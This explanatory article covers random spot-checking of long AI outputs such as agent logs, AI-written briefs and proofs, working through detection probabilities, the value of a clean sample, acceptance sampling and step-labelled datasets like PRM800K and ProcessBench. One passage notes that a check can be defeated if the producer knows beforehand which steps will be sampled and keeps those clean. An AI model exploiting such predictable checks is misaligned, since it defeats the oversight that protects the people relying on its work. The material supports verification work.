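# Random spot-checking of segments, claims and steps in long model outputs

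## What spot-checking is and the arithmetic of catching an error

Spot-checking means judging a large body of work by examining a small part of it. The practice is very old. GAO's *Using Statistical Sampling* (1992), a manual for evaluators at the audit office of the US Congress, mentions farmers who judged a wheat field by rubbing the husks off a few ears. In random spot-checking, the checker picks the part at random, so they can calculate how likely the check was to catch a mistake. The method is now useful for checking the output of AI systems, which write reports, proofs and logs longer than most people will read.

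Suppose an AI agent (a program that carries out a task on its own by issuing a long series of commands) has moved a company's customer database to a new server and left a record of 200 steps. The engineer responsible has time to read 20 of them properly, so she picks 20 at random and finds nothing wrong. If exactly one of the 200 steps was faulty, she had a one in ten chance of seeing it.

A *unit* is the part of an output that a person checks in one go, which is a step in the example but could also be a claim, a line of a proof or a segment of text. The output has $N$ units, of which $k$ are faulty, and the checker's *budget* $b$ is the number of units she can check. In the example, $N = 200$ and $b = 20$. A *sparse error* affects one unit or very few. A *critical error* is enough by itself to make the whole output wrong or unusable. An error can be either without being the other (a typo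 in a comment is sparse and harmless), but a single command that deletes the wrong table is both. This is the hard case for sampling, because the error does the most damage and the checker can catch it only if her sample includes that one unit. A *clean sample*, or a *pass*, is a sample in which the checker found no error.

### Finding, estimating, certifying

The engineer might want to find an error if there is one, estimate how often the agent errs, or certify that the migration as a whole is sound. People tend to confuse these aims, but a sample of 20 is much more useful for some than for others.

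Finding an error takes the fewest checks, since one bad step is enough to send the work back, however many others there are. Estimating a rate takes far more. If the engineer finds 2 faulty steps among her 20, her best guess for the fault rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, treats detection and estimation as separate calculations. In his estimation example, a vet must test 545 cattle to estimate the share carrying a disease to within three percentage points when the true share is around 15%. The vet would need to test only 19 to have a 95% chance of including at least one infected animal.

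If one critical error ruins an output, certifying the output as sound means establishing that no unit contains such an error, and no sample can do that. *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit* (2006), a note on checking election results by the MIT cryptographer Ronald Rivest, says that auditors would in the worst case have to test everything to determine whether *any* fraud occurred. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, which concerns animal health, adds that the test applied to every individual must also be perfect.

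Sampling can provide evidence that the number of faulty units is below a stated figure, which is often good enough. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, describes how the US military applied the method to bullets in the Second World War, when testing every bullet would have left none to ship. The purpose was to decide whether a lot was likely to be acceptable, which the page distinguishes from estimating the lot's quality. An army can accept a few duds in a crate, but that tolerance does not carry over to a proof, which fails if any step its conclusion needs is false, however high the share of correct steps.

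### The chance of missing every error

The engineer draws without replacement, meaning that she never reads the same step twice. There are $\binom{N}{b}$ possible sets of $b$ steps, and a fair draw makes them all equally likely. A set misses every error if it consists entirely of the $N-k$ good steps, and there are $\binom{N-k}{b}$ such sets. So

$$P(\text{miss all } k) = \binom{N-k}{b} \Big/ \binom{N}{b}.$$

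This is the hypergeometric probability that the sample contains no errors. If the checker recognises every error she looks at, her probability of catching at least one is one minus this number.

The binomial coefficients are unwieldy, but there is an easier way to write the same quantity. Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, point out that the sample and the errors can swap roles. Think of the 20 sampled steps as fixed, and of the errors as landing one after another on distinct steps. The first lands outside the sample with probability $(N-b)/N$, the next with probability $(N-b-1)/(N-1)$, and so on for $k$ factors:

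$$P(\text{miss all } k) = \frac{N-b}{N}\cdot\frac{N-b-1}{N-1}\cdots\frac{N-b-k+1}{N-k+1}.$$

With one error only the first factor remains. The miss probability is $180/200$ and the detection probability is $b/N = 20/200$, or 10%. Nothing clever in the choice of steps improves on this unless the checker knows something about where errors tend to be. For five errors scattered over the record the product is

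$$\frac{180}{200}\cdot\frac{179}{199}\cdot\frac{178}{198}\cdot\frac{177}{197}\cdot\frac{176}{196} \approx 0.587,$$

so the engineer has about a 41% chance of meeting at least one of them. Each factor is close to 0.9, and $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$ is a good enough approximation for mental arithmetic.

Turned round, the formula gives the budget needed for a chosen detection probability. For 95% with a single error the engineer must read 190 of the 200 steps, which is hardly sampling any more. For five errors she must read 90. Aslam and colleagues offer a version for a pocket calculator, which in the present notation is

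$$b \approx \left(N - \frac{k-1}{2}\right)\left(1 - 0.05^{1/k}\right),$$

rounded up. They prove that it never gives too small a sample. With $N=200$ and $k=5$ it comes to 89.2, hence 90, which is also the exact answer. The table gives values for the 200-step record; its third column anticipates a checker who recognises only 80% of the errors she reads.

| Faulty steps among 200 | Detection with 20 checks, perfect checker | Detection with 20 checks, checker who recognises 80% | Checks needed for 95%, perfect checker |
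|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 8% | 190 |
| 2 | 19% | 15% | 155 |
| 5 | 41% | 34% | 90 |
| 10 | 66% | 57% | 51 |
| 20 | 89% | 82% | 27 |

The number of checks needed to catch an error falls steeply as the number of errors grows, so spot-checking is good at detecting sloppy work but poor at catching a careful worker's single slip.

People often state a checking policy as a percentage ("we review 10% of the logs"), and the formula shows why this settles little. Rivest uses a shortcut, the *rule of three*: for 95% detection, check enough units that you would expect about three faulty ones among them, which means $b \approx 3N/k$. By this rule a 1% sample is adequate only if at least 300 units are faulty, and a 10% sample only if about 30 are. (The rule describes sampling with replacement and so errs on the safe side. In the 200-step record a 10% sample reaches 95% at 27 faulty steps.)

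For a given *rate* of faults, the size of the output hardly affects the number of checks needed. If 2.5% of steps are faulty, a record of 200 steps takes 90 checks and a record of 2,000 takes about 115, although that is nearly half of the first record and under 6% of the second. Rivest compares this to sand in which a fixed fraction of the grains is black: a handful will contain a black grain whether it comes from a bucket or a beach.

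For a fixed number of faults, the budget grows in proportion to $N$. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) applies the same formula to the compressed files in which people distribute AI models. The file for a seven-billion-parameter model divides into about 27 million small blocks. If someone has tampered with 100 of them, checking about 810,000 random blocks, or 3% of the file, gives a 95% chance of detecting the tampering. A computer can recompute that many blocks, but a person could not read that many segments. If only one block is altered, the requirement rises to 95% of the file.

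### Checkers who overlook errors

So far we have assumed that the engineer recognises every faulty step she reads, but real readers miss some. *Checker sensitivity*, written $s$, is the chance that a checker recognises a faulty unit when looking at it. With one error, the sample must contain the faulty step and the checker must notice the fault, so the detection probability is $s \cdot b/N$. At a sensitivity of 0.8, the engineer's 10% chance of catching the error falls to 8%.

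With several errors the calculation needs a sum, because the sample may contain none, one or more of them, and the engineer may catch or miss each one she reads. If the sample contains $y$ errors, she misses them all with probability $(1-s)^y$. Multiplying this by the hypergeometric probability of each $y$ and adding the results gives her chance of missing every error. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the "clean trade" of aquatic animals* gives this calculation for infected animals and imperfect diagnostic tests, and also allows for positive results on healthy animals. For five errors, a sensitivity of 0.8 lowers the engineer's chance of catching at least one from 41% to 34%, and raises the number of steps she must read for a 95% chance from 90 to 112.

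An engineer with a sensitivity of 0.8 who reads all 200 steps still misses a single error one time in five, so a 95% chance of catching it requires a second reader or a better method of checking.

A checker who works faster covers more steps but catches a smaller share of the errors in them. For a single error in a 200-step output, the chance of catching it is $s \cdot b / 200$, where $s$ is the sensitivity and $b$ is the number of randomly chosen steps checked. Checking 20 steps at a sensitivity of 0.8 gives an 8% chance, while skimming 40 steps at 0.5 gives 10%, so skimming is better. This holds only if those sensitivities apply to the error in question, and for critical errors they may well not. A quick glance may catch a wrong figure in a summary table but miss a subtly wrong condition in a database query. An average sensitivity measured mostly on easy errors will overstate the chance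 of catching a hard one.

### What a clean sample says about the rate of errors

Suppose the 20 steps are clean. One conclusion concerns the process that made the record, meaning the rate $p$ at which this agent, on work of this kind, produces faulty steps. If faults occur independently, 20 steps come out clean with probability $(1-p)^{20}$. Rates for which this is below 5% are hard to reconcile with what the engineer saw. The largest rate that survives is the solution of $(1-p)^b = 0.05$:

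$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/b}.$$

For $b = 20$ this is 13.9%, so twenty clean steps are compatible with an agent that gets about one step in seven wrong, or an average of about 28 in a 200-step job. An agent that errs once in 200 steps would give the engineer a clean sample about nine times in ten.

If $b$ randomly chosen units all pass, the 95% upper bound on the fault rate $p$ is about $3/b$. This follows from taking logarithms of $(1-p)^b = 0.05$, since $\ln 0.05 = -2.996$, close to $-3$, and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who report operations without a complication, and states it for more than 30 cases. The rule gives 15% for 20 clean units, slightly above the exact bound. For 30 it gives 10% against an exact 9.5%, and for 100 the two agree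 to within a tenth of a percentage point. By the same rule, a checker needs about 300 clean units to claim a fault rate below 1%.

The 95% in this bound means that any fault rate above 14% would have yielded a clean sample less than one time in twenty. It is not the probability that the agent's fault rate is below 14%. *Confidence Probability versus Detection Probability*, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, separates two statements that auditors often treat as one. Before drawing a sample, an auditor can say "we will detect more than 5 defective items with 95% probability". After a clean draw, the auditor says "we believe there are no more than 5". The two probabilities can differ considerably for the same sample size, since both depend on what the auditor thought about the inventory beforehand. The 14% bound also describes a process rather than this particular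 record, whose 180 unread steps need a separate calculation.

### Drawing the sample, and choosing the unit

The miss formula holds wherever the errors are, even if someone placed them on purpose, because its only source of chance is the random draw. If the draw isn't random, the formula can't give the probability of missing an error. GAO requires that every element have a known, non-zero chance of selection and that the procedure actually carry out the random method. Its example of failure is an inspector of poison gas shells who looks at those nearest the bunker entrance. The engineer who reads only the first 20 steps of the log makes the same mistake and has no chance of finding an error at step 137.

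Picking steps that look suspicious is a reasonable way to hunt for errors, and an experienced engineer may find more that way than by picking at random. But if those steps turn out to be fine, she can't use that result to estimate the error rate in the others. If she instead reads every tenth step from a random starting point, each step has a one-in-ten chance of being read, so her chance of catching a single error is still 10%. But if the agent makes the same mistake every tenth step, she catches all of those errors or none. With five such errors, her chance of catching any is 10%, compared with 41% if she had picked each step independently with a one-in-ten chance.

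The sample must also be drawn after the output is final. In Rivest's model, the adversary acts first and the auditors sample afterwards. If the order is reversed, the guarantee fails, because anyone who knew the 20 step numbers beforehand could keep those steps free of errors, and the check would find nothing, however many of the other 180 were bad. The engineer therefore saves a copy of the record, numbers its steps, and only then rolls dice or runs a random number generator.

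In a spot-check of text, a unit should be whatever one check can settle. Similarly, PNNL's *Presence/Absence Discovery Sampling (Discover Unacceptable Grid Cells)*, a guide to software for planning searches for contamination, bases the size of a grid cell on the area that one swab or wipe covers.

Grouping steps into blocks doesn't change the chance of catching a single error if the reading time stays the same. If the engineer divides her record into 20 blocks of ten steps and reads two whole blocks, she still reads 20 steps and has a 10% chance. With five errors, her chance of catching at least one is 45% if they lie in five different blocks but 10% if they all lie in one, so a checker who reads in blocks is less likely to catch an error when the errors cluster.

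Checking the same amount of output in smaller units can greatly raise the chance of catching a fault that affects many of them. Suppose an agent copied 10,000 customer records in 200 batches of 50, and every record in one batch is wrong. An engineer who checks 20 whole batches at random reads 1,000 records and has a 10% chance of finding the bad batch. If she instead draws 1,000 individual records at random from the whole database, her chance of finding at least one of the 50 faulty records is above 99%. About 580 records would give her a 95% chance.

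Some errors, though, involve more than one unit. If step 12 sets a date format and step 150 relies on a different one, each step may look correct when read alone. A checker who reads only the sampled steps would need both to see the contradiction, and a random sample of 20 steps out of 200 has just under a 1% chance of including both.

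## What a pass says about a report of 80 claims when five are checked

An editor at a digital library receives an AI-written research brief that makes 80 factual claims. She has time to check five of them, and all five hold up. The miss formula gives the chance that a flawed brief would pass this check, but she wants to know the chance that this brief is sound, given that it passed. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, call this the *predictive value of a pass* and study how it changes when reports grow longer and the time for checking them stays the same.

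### From the miss formula to the value of a pass

Their model has two kinds of report. A sound report contains no false claims, and a flawed one contains exactly $k$, where a claim counts as false if the evidence fails to support it. Before checking anything, the reader has some probability $g$ in mind that the report is sound, which is her *prior*. She then checks $b$ of the $N$ claims at random and recognises every false claim she reads. A sound report always passes. A flawed one passes with probability $q$, which is just the miss formula under a shorter name. With two false claims among 80 and five checks,

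$$q = \frac{75}{80}\cdot\frac{74}{79} \approx 0.878.$$

Now imagine 1,000 such briefs, 500 of them sound and 500 flawed. All the sound ones pass, and so do about 439 of the flawed ones. Of the 939 briefs that pass, 500 are sound, so the value of a pass is 500/939, or 53%. In general, Bayes' rule divides the probability that a report is sound and passes by the total probability that a report passes:

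$$P(\text{sound}\mid\text{pass}) = \frac{g}{g + (1-g)\,q}.$$

An editor who would have given even odds before the check has gained three percentage points from it.

The result depends on $g$, which someone has to assume. Writing the rule in odds separates the assumption from the evidence:

$$\frac{P(\text{sound}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{flawed}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{g}{1-g}\cdot\frac{1}{q}.$$

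A pass multiplies the editor's starting odds by $1/q$, which is 1.14 here. If she started at 90%, she ends at 91%, and if she started at 20%, she ends at 22%. For a brief of ten claims with two false ones, passing five checks would have multiplied her odds by 4.5.

### Why true claims make a flawed report pass more often

Both briefs contain two false claims, and the check is less informative for the longer one only because it has 70 more true claims. The editor's first draw has a one in five chance of landing on a false claim in the ten-claim brief, but only one in forty in the 80-claim brief. Sound briefs pass at any length, and long flawed briefs pass almost as often, so a pass no longer separates the two. Bańka and Chudziak prove that a pass always becomes less informative as $N$ grows with $k$ and $b$ fixed, because every factor in the product form of the miss formula rises with $N$.

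The table gives the model's exact values for reports with two false claims and a prior probability of one half. The last two columns show how many claims the editor must check for a pass to raise that probability to 0.8 or 0.9.

| Claims in the report | Chance that a flawed report passes five checks | Value of that pass | Checks needed for 0.8 | Checks needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 5 | 7 |
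| 20 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 10 | 13 |
| 40 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 20 | 27 |
| 80 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 40 | 53 |

An editor who can check only five claims can reach the target of 0.8 by asking for reports of at most ten claims. Bańka and Chudziak suggest two remedies, limiting the length and checking more claims. They also show how to choose the target. If publishing a sound report gains $V$ and publishing a flawed one loses $L$, publishing after a pass is worthwhile when the value of the pass is at least $L/(V+L)$. A target of 0.8 suits a library for which a flawed brief does four times as much harm as a sound one does good. For that library, passing five checks, or even 39, is not enough to justify publishing an 80-claim brief.

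The share of reports that pass is a poor guide to their quality. If half the reports are flawed and five claims are checked in each, 61% of ten-claim reports pass, compared with 94% of 80-claim reports. A library whose reports grew from ten claims to 80 would think that quality had improved if it tracked only its pass rate.

Bańka and Chudziak tested the model on artificial reports assembled from FEVEROUS and FEVER, two public collections of claims labelled by whether the evidence supports them. FEVEROUS draws its evidence from text and tables, FEVER from text only. For each setting they built 1,000 sound reports from supported claims and 1,000 flawed ones with one, two or five unsupported claims mixed in. They then ran 20 random spot-checks on each report, using the labels as a perfect checker. On FEVEROUS, with five claims checked and two false, going from 10 to 80 claims raised the share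 of flawed reports that passed from 0.220 to 0.880. The share of passing reports that were sound fell from 0.820 to 0.532. The FEVER figures were within a few thousandths of these. Checking more claims helped modestly. With five false claims among 80, going from three checks to ten raised the share of passing reports that were sound from 0.550 to 0.667.

The close match between experiment and formula confirms only the arithmetic. Claims were checked using their labels, so their wording had no effect, and drawing coloured balls from an urn would have produced the same numbers. Because no AI system wrote the reports and no person checked them, the experiment does not show how often AI systems write reports with two false claims among 80, or how many of those false claims a human fact-checker would recognise. The model also treats all claims as equally important and assumes that errors occur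 independently, and Bańka and Chudziak name both as limits.

Bańka and Chudziak's prior that a report is sound deserves more suspicion than they give it, since they use 0.5 for both ten claims and 80. If a system gets each claim wrong at some steady rate, and half of its ten-claim reports are sound, then only one in 256 of its 80-claim reports will be sound. Longer reports from such a system contain more errors, so the errors are easier to find. When Bańka and Chudziak let a fifth of the claims be false at every length, the value of a pass fell only from 0.819 to 0.761. But this still assumes that half of the reports are sound at both lengths, which a steady error rate rules out.

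### Consumer's risk

Factories faced the editor's problem long before libraries did. In *acceptance sampling*, a buyer decides whether to take a batch of goods, called a lot, by inspecting a sample from it. Dodge and Romig (1929) described the method for the Bell telephone system in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*. They first considered the guarantee a buyer would most like to have, that no more than a stated share of delivered lots are bad. Among lots delivered on the strength of a sample, the bad share is one minus the predictive value of a pass. They decided against this guarantee because calculating it requires knowing how often the producer submits bad lots. Without definite information about the producer, and assurance that its performance would stay the same, they thought the figure might mislead.

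They chose a guarantee that needs no prior. The buyer names a *tolerance*, the share of defective pieces that marks the border between a satisfactory and an unsatisfactory lot. The *consumer's risk* is the probability that a lot exactly at the tolerance passes inspection. Worse lots pass less often, so no bad lot has a higher chance of passing than this, however many the producer sends. If the editor sets the tolerance at two false claims, her consumer's risk is $q$, or 88%. She would have to check 55 of the 80 claims to bring it down to 10%, which the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives as a common choice.

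A low consumer's risk does not guarantee that most of the lots that pass are good. If a supplier sends only bad lots, every lot that passes is bad, even at a risk of 10%. The sampling only reduces the number of bad lots the buyer accepts without a full inspection.

Dodge and Romig also wanted to inspect as few pieces as possible on average while keeping the risk at the chosen level, which led them to accept samples with some defects. In their example, a lot has 1,000 pieces, the tolerance is 5% defective, the consumer's risk is 10%, and the producer normally runs at 1% defective. Their best plan inspects 130 pieces and accepts the lot if at most three are defective. Otherwise, the inspector checks the whole lot. Because a few normal lots fail by chance, the average is 164 pieces inspected per lot. A plan that tolerates no defects would need a sample of only 44 for the same protection, but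 more than a third of normal lots would fail, raising the average to about 385. A reader concerned about a critical error can't use this reduction in inspection, because it depends on accepting samples with defects.

### Mood's theorem

Dodge and Romig remarked that inspection would often be unnecessary if a producer's quality never varied by more than chance. The statistician Alexander Mood proved in 1943 that a sample would not help in that case, even if the constant quality were poor. Barnett (1991), in *The Validity of Sampling Theory ...... A Response*, goes through the proof to correct a magazine article that had misread it.

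Suppose that every claim is false with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. Let $r$ be the number of false claims among the $b$ that the editor checks, and $m$ the number among the $N-b$ that she leaves unread. The total $r+m$ follows a binomial distribution. Given that total, the chance that exactly $r$ of the false claims fall into the sample is hypergeometric. The joint probability is the product of the two:

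$$P(r,m) = \frac{\binom{b}{r}\binom{N-b}{m}}{\binom{N}{r+m}}\cdot\binom{N}{r+m}\,p^{\,r+m}(1-p)^{N-r-m}.$$

The binomial coefficient of the total cancels, and the rest splits in two:

$$P(r,m) = \left[\binom{b}{r}p^{r}(1-p)^{b-r}\right]\cdot\left[\binom{N-b}{m}p^{m}(1-p)^{N-b-m}\right].$$

One bracket contains only $r$ and the other only $m$, so the two numbers are independent. If 2.5% of all claims are false, the editor's 75 unread claims contain 1.9 false ones on average, whether her five checks were all clean or all bad. If she corrects what she finds, a brief that failed her check ends up, on average, as good as one that passed. *Sampling Plan for Incoming Material Inspection at Sanden* (Puntel, 1995), a thesis about a maker of car air-conditioning compressors, describes the same effect in factory inspection. When all lots are of the same quality, some pass and some fail, but those that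 pass are no better than those that fail.

Barnett shows that a sample carries some information about the lot because it is part of the lot, contrary to the magazine article's conclusion that it carries none. The number of defects in the sample has a correlation of $\sqrt{b/N}$ with the number in the whole lot, which is 0.25 for five claims out of 80. Checking the five claims reduces the editor's uncertainty about the total, measured as variance, by $b/N$, or 6.25%. The reduction equals the share of the brief that she has read because she has learned nothing about the other claims.

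A pass raises the probability that a report is sound partly because five of its claims are now known to be true. More usefully, it is also evidence about the unread claims if we drop Mood's assumption that $p$ is the same for every report. Suppose that the AI system gets 1% of claims wrong when its source documents are clean and 20% wrong when they are badly scanned, that half of the briefs come from each kind of source, and that the editor can't tell which kind she has. Before the check, she expects 7.9 false claims among the 75 she will not read. Five clean checks are almost three times as likely with good sources (0.95) as with bad ones (0.33), so after a pass she puts the probability of good sources at 74% and expects 4.4 false claims in the unread part. If one of the five checked claims is false, the probability falls to about 10% and she expects 13.5.

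Mood's theorem still holds within each kind of brief. But the editor learned which kind she probably had, and that gives a Bayesian information about the claims nobody has read. How much she can learn depends on how different the kinds are. If the two error rates were 10% and 11%, she would learn almost nothing from five checks.

By this standard, a pass on one of Bańka and Chudziak's 80-claim reports reveals very little about the claims left unread. Half of the reports have two false claims and half have none, so the 75 unread claims contain 0.938 false ones on average before a check and 0.935 after a pass. A pass thus raised the probability of a sound report by three points almost entirely because five claims had been verified. The number of false claims per report has a variance of 1 in this mixture and would have a variance of 0.99 in a stable process with the same average, so the mixture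 is barely distinguishable from the case that Mood described. If the reports had ten claims instead of 80, the variances would be further apart (1 for the mixture and 0.9 for the stable process), and a pass would lower the expected number of false claims in the unread half from 0.5 to 0.36. In the example with the scanned documents, the variance is about 65, against 7.5 for a stable process.

### Checking everything or nothing

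If a sample from a stable process reveals nothing about the rest, there is little reason to check some of a report and leave the remainder. W. Edwards Deming, the American statistician of quality control, turned this into a rule. Let $c$ be the cost of checking one unit and $d$ the damage from one error that gets through. If the editor checks $b$ of the $N$ claims and corrects whatever she finds, her expected cost is

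$$bc + (N-b)\,p\,d = Npd + b\,(c - pd).$$

This is linear in $b$, so its minimum is at one end of the range. She should check nothing if the error rate $p$ is below $c/d$ and everything if it is above.

SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) reproduces two examples from Deming's book *Out of the Crisis*. A television maker tested every integrated circuit it bought, at $0.30 each. A bad circuit that slipped through cost $30 to repair, so testing every circuit would save money only if more than 1% were bad, the break-even rate. The actual defect rate was 0.015%, so testing wasted nearly 30 cents per circuit, or $17.76 on a set with 60 circuits. In a department store, checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500. The break-even rate was 0.05% and the actual rate was 0.1%, so the store did best to check every transaction.

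The rule's assumptions fit televisions better than reports. Deming assumed that the maker tests the finished set, so a bad circuit is always found and $d$ is a repair bill. A false claim in a published brief may never be found, and $d$ then has to cover the harm to people who relied on it. The formula also assumes that each error adds its own damage. If a single false claim makes the whole brief useless, the case for checking only some of the claims is weaker. With 2.5% of claims false, checking and correcting the first five of the 80 raises the chance that the brief is entirely sound from 13% to 15%, while doing the same for the last five raises it from 88% to 100%.

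Puntel's more practical objection is that people seldom know the numbers. To estimate $p$, someone has to inspect many units before deciding whether to inspect, and repeat this from time to time because $p$ may drift. The costs come from several departments, and two reasonable analysts can arrive at quite different figures. An unsure analyst will tend to overstate $d$ and end up recommending that the company check everything.

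Sampling is worth its cost when the error rate might differ from one report to the next. In the earlier example of a system with clean and badly scanned sources, suppose that a check costs $5 and a missed false claim costs $50. The break-even error rate is 10% and the average is 10.5%, so checking all 80 claims for $400 is slightly better than checking none, which has an expected cost of $420. The editor could instead check five claims, stop if they are clean, and otherwise check the rest. The first five checks cost $25. About 64% of briefs pass, leaving an expected $220 of damage each, and the others cost a further $375 each to check. The average total is about $301 per brief. If every brief had an error rate of 10.5%, the same procedure would cost about $411, which is more than checking everything. The variation between briefs therefore lowers the cost of this procedure by about $110 per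 brief.

Factories have found such variation hard to remove. Papadakis, who applied Deming's criterion to several manufacturing cases, notes that it assumes continuous monitoring of the process, with no batches arriving from periods when the process was out of control. The manufacturers aimed to improve each process until full inspection could stop, but in several cases it was still necessary after a long period. Puntel still sees a use for sampling because good processes sometimes go wrong, reliable suppliers have bad months, and carriers damage goods on the way. Hald (1978), in *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes*, says the classical inspection plans place limits on bad lots to protect against outliers.

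SPC for Excel adds that even where Deming's rule recommends no inspection, the buyer should inspect often enough to know that the supplier's process is still in control. For this purpose the checks can come from one lot or many, and Barnett notes that samples taken straight from the process work just as well. If an editor checks five claims in each of 60 briefs and all 300 are clean, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the system's error rate. A single bad brief could still go unnoticed, because only the five checks within it can expose it. If a fifth of its claims are false, those checks will find at least one false claim about two times in three.

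## Accurate steps and valid wholes in labelled mathematical solutions

A reader of a research brief may care mainly about *per-unit accuracy*, the share of units that are correct, but a reader of a proof needs the whole output to be correct (*whole-output validity*). Per-unit accuracy can be very high even when almost no outputs are valid as a whole.

Suppose an AI system gets each step right with probability $a$, independently of the others, and writes a proof of $n$ steps, all of which the conclusion needs. The proof is valid with probability $a^n$. At 99% accuracy and 200 steps this is

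$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.134,$$

so almost seven in eight of the system's proofs contain an error. For even odds of a valid proof the system would need an accuracy of 99.65%, or about one error in 290 steps.

### From clean steps to whole proofs

A referee draws $b$ steps at random from the system's proofs and finds no error. The bound on the fault rate that the engineer used for her agent, turned round, says that at 95% confidence the accuracy $a$ is at least $0.05^{1/b}$. Because $a^n$ rises with $a$, raising both sides to the power $n$ keeps the inequality:

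$$a \ge 0.05^{1/b} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad a^n \ge 0.05^{n/b}.$$

If 100 checked steps contain no errors, step accuracy is at least 97.05%. The chance that a 200-step proof is valid is then at least $0.05^{2}$, or 0.25%.

| Clean steps checked | Per-step accuracy, at least | Validity of a 200-step proof, at least | Same effort in whole proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97.05% | 0.25% | half |
| 200 | 98.51% | 5% | 1 |
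| 400 | 99.25% | 22% | 2 |
| 1,000 | 99.70% | 55% | 5 |
| 6,000 | 99.95% | 90% | 30 |

Reading $m$ whole proofs and finding them all valid gives a lower bound of $0.05^{1/m}$ on validity. If steps fail independently, finding no errors in $b = mn$ scattered steps gives the same bound, so scattering the checks gains nothing. Reading whole proofs is safer because its bound requires only that the proofs be independent of one another, while the steps inside a proof can depend on each other in any way.

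The 0.25% is the worst case that the sample leaves open, and the referee's best guess should be higher. If she considered every accuracy from 0 to 100% equally likely beforehand, her belief after $b$ clean steps has density $(b+1)a^b$, and averaging $a^n$ over it gives

$$\int_0^1 a^n\,(b+1)\,a^b\,da = \frac{b+1}{n+b+1}.$$

For $b = 100$ and $n = 200$ this is 34%. The gap between 0.25% and 34% shows how little she can conclude from 100 clean steps. If all 100 came from the proof she is judging, only the other 100 are unchecked, and the two figures become 5% and 50%.

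### When steps do not fail independently

When step errors are not independent, average step accuracy is a poor guide to how many proofs are valid. Suppose a system writes 100 proofs of 200 steps each and gets 99% of the steps right. If all the errors are in one proof, 99% of the proofs are valid. If every proof has two wrong steps, no proof is valid. Real errors probably fall between these extremes, since one misreading of a problem can make a run of steps wrong without affecting other proofs.

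Some wrong steps do no harm. A system may notice and correct a mistake, leaving a false step in the record but a valid solution. Under the labelling rules of *VersaPRM* (2025), a good step can correct an earlier mistake. Other steps are redundant. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, had people label long reasoning records from three AI models and found that, on average, 27% of the sections did not help to reach an answer. If 27% of the steps in the 200-step proof were redundant, only 146 would have to be right, and at 99% accuracy the chance of a valid proof would rise from 13% to 23%. Models correct their mistakes less often than the text of such records suggests. About 68% of the passages in which a model went back over its own work did not lead to the right answer.

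Omissions, by contrast, can make a proof invalid even when all its steps are correct, as when a proof by cases leaves out a case. No random sample of steps, however large, can include the missing case, so the bound $0.05^{n/b}$ doesn't cover this kind of failure.

### PRM800K

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) presents PRM800K, a dataset in which hired labellers judged about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to competition mathematics problems. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the solutions. Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct, easy to verify and moved the solution forward, neutral if it was acceptable but made no progress, and negative otherwise. They knew the right final answer but did not see a reference solution, which might have biased them towards one route. Before the main phase, each labeller had to agree with the researchers on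 at least 75% of 30 test questions.

In the main phase, labellers stopped at the first negative step. The researchers were comparing two ways of training a *reward model*, a program that scores solutions. A *process reward model* learned from step labels, while the other model learned only from whether the final answer was right. Both kinds of label give the same information about a correct solution, but step labels also show where the first mistake is in a wrong one. Labelling later mistakes too would have given the process model a larger advantage.

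The researchers also chose to label solutions that ended in a wrong answer but that the current scorer rated highly, because labelling obvious mistakes would have done little to improve it. Each of these solutions must have contained at least one bad step that the scorer had missed. The researchers tested this choice in a smaller experiment, with their largest process reward model supplying the labels because human labels were too expensive. In each training set, 80% of the solutions were the highest-rated ones with wrong answers. Judged by the slopes of the learning curves, this was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling solutions at random. A preliminary attempt to retrain the selecting model between rounds brought no further gain.

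On 234 questions from recent school and competition exams, the process model, trained on step labels, picked a correct answer from 100 attempts per question 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the model trained on final answers and 61.3% for choosing the most common answer.

In PRM800K, 73.1% of the labelled steps were correct, but only 14.2% of the solutions ended correctly. The true gap is probably wider. Each solution in the main phase contributed about ten labels, at most one of them negative. No more than about a tenth of the labels can therefore be negative, and the 73.1% must leave out most neutral steps. This means roughly nine in ten labelled steps were acceptable, although six in seven solutions were wrong. These figures do not estimate how often GPT-4 erred, because the researchers deliberately collected wrong solutions.

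The share of correct steps also depends on the rule for counting steps after the first error, so a reported step accuracy means little without that rule. Suppose a 20-step solution miscalculates a value at step 5, and every later step applies valid algebra to that value. Counting only the miscalculation as wrong gives 95% correct. Stopping at the first error, as Lightman's labellers did, gives four correct steps out of five, or 80%. *AutoPRM* (2024) describes a rule that marks every step after the first significant error as incorrect, which gives 20%.

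### Where the first error falls

In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) avoided the ambiguity by labelling only the earliest error in each solution. They collected 3,400 solutions by twelve AI models to problems from GSM8K (grade-school maths), MATH (competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (both mostly Olympiad level). One of the same models divided the solutions into steps of comparable size. Annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics then named the first wrong step or declared the solution correct. Each solution had at most five annotators and was kept only if three of them agreed.

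The annotators often disagreed, and the researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly for this reason. Among the flawed solutions they kept, the first three annotators all agreed on 67% of those from GSM8K but only 48% of those from Omni-MATH, even though they had reference solutions. A referee checking a sampled step from a hard proof may therefore have a sensitivity well below one.

The dataset contains equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, so it can show how often a right answer rests on a faulty step:

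| Problem set | Right final answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% |
| MATH | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8% |

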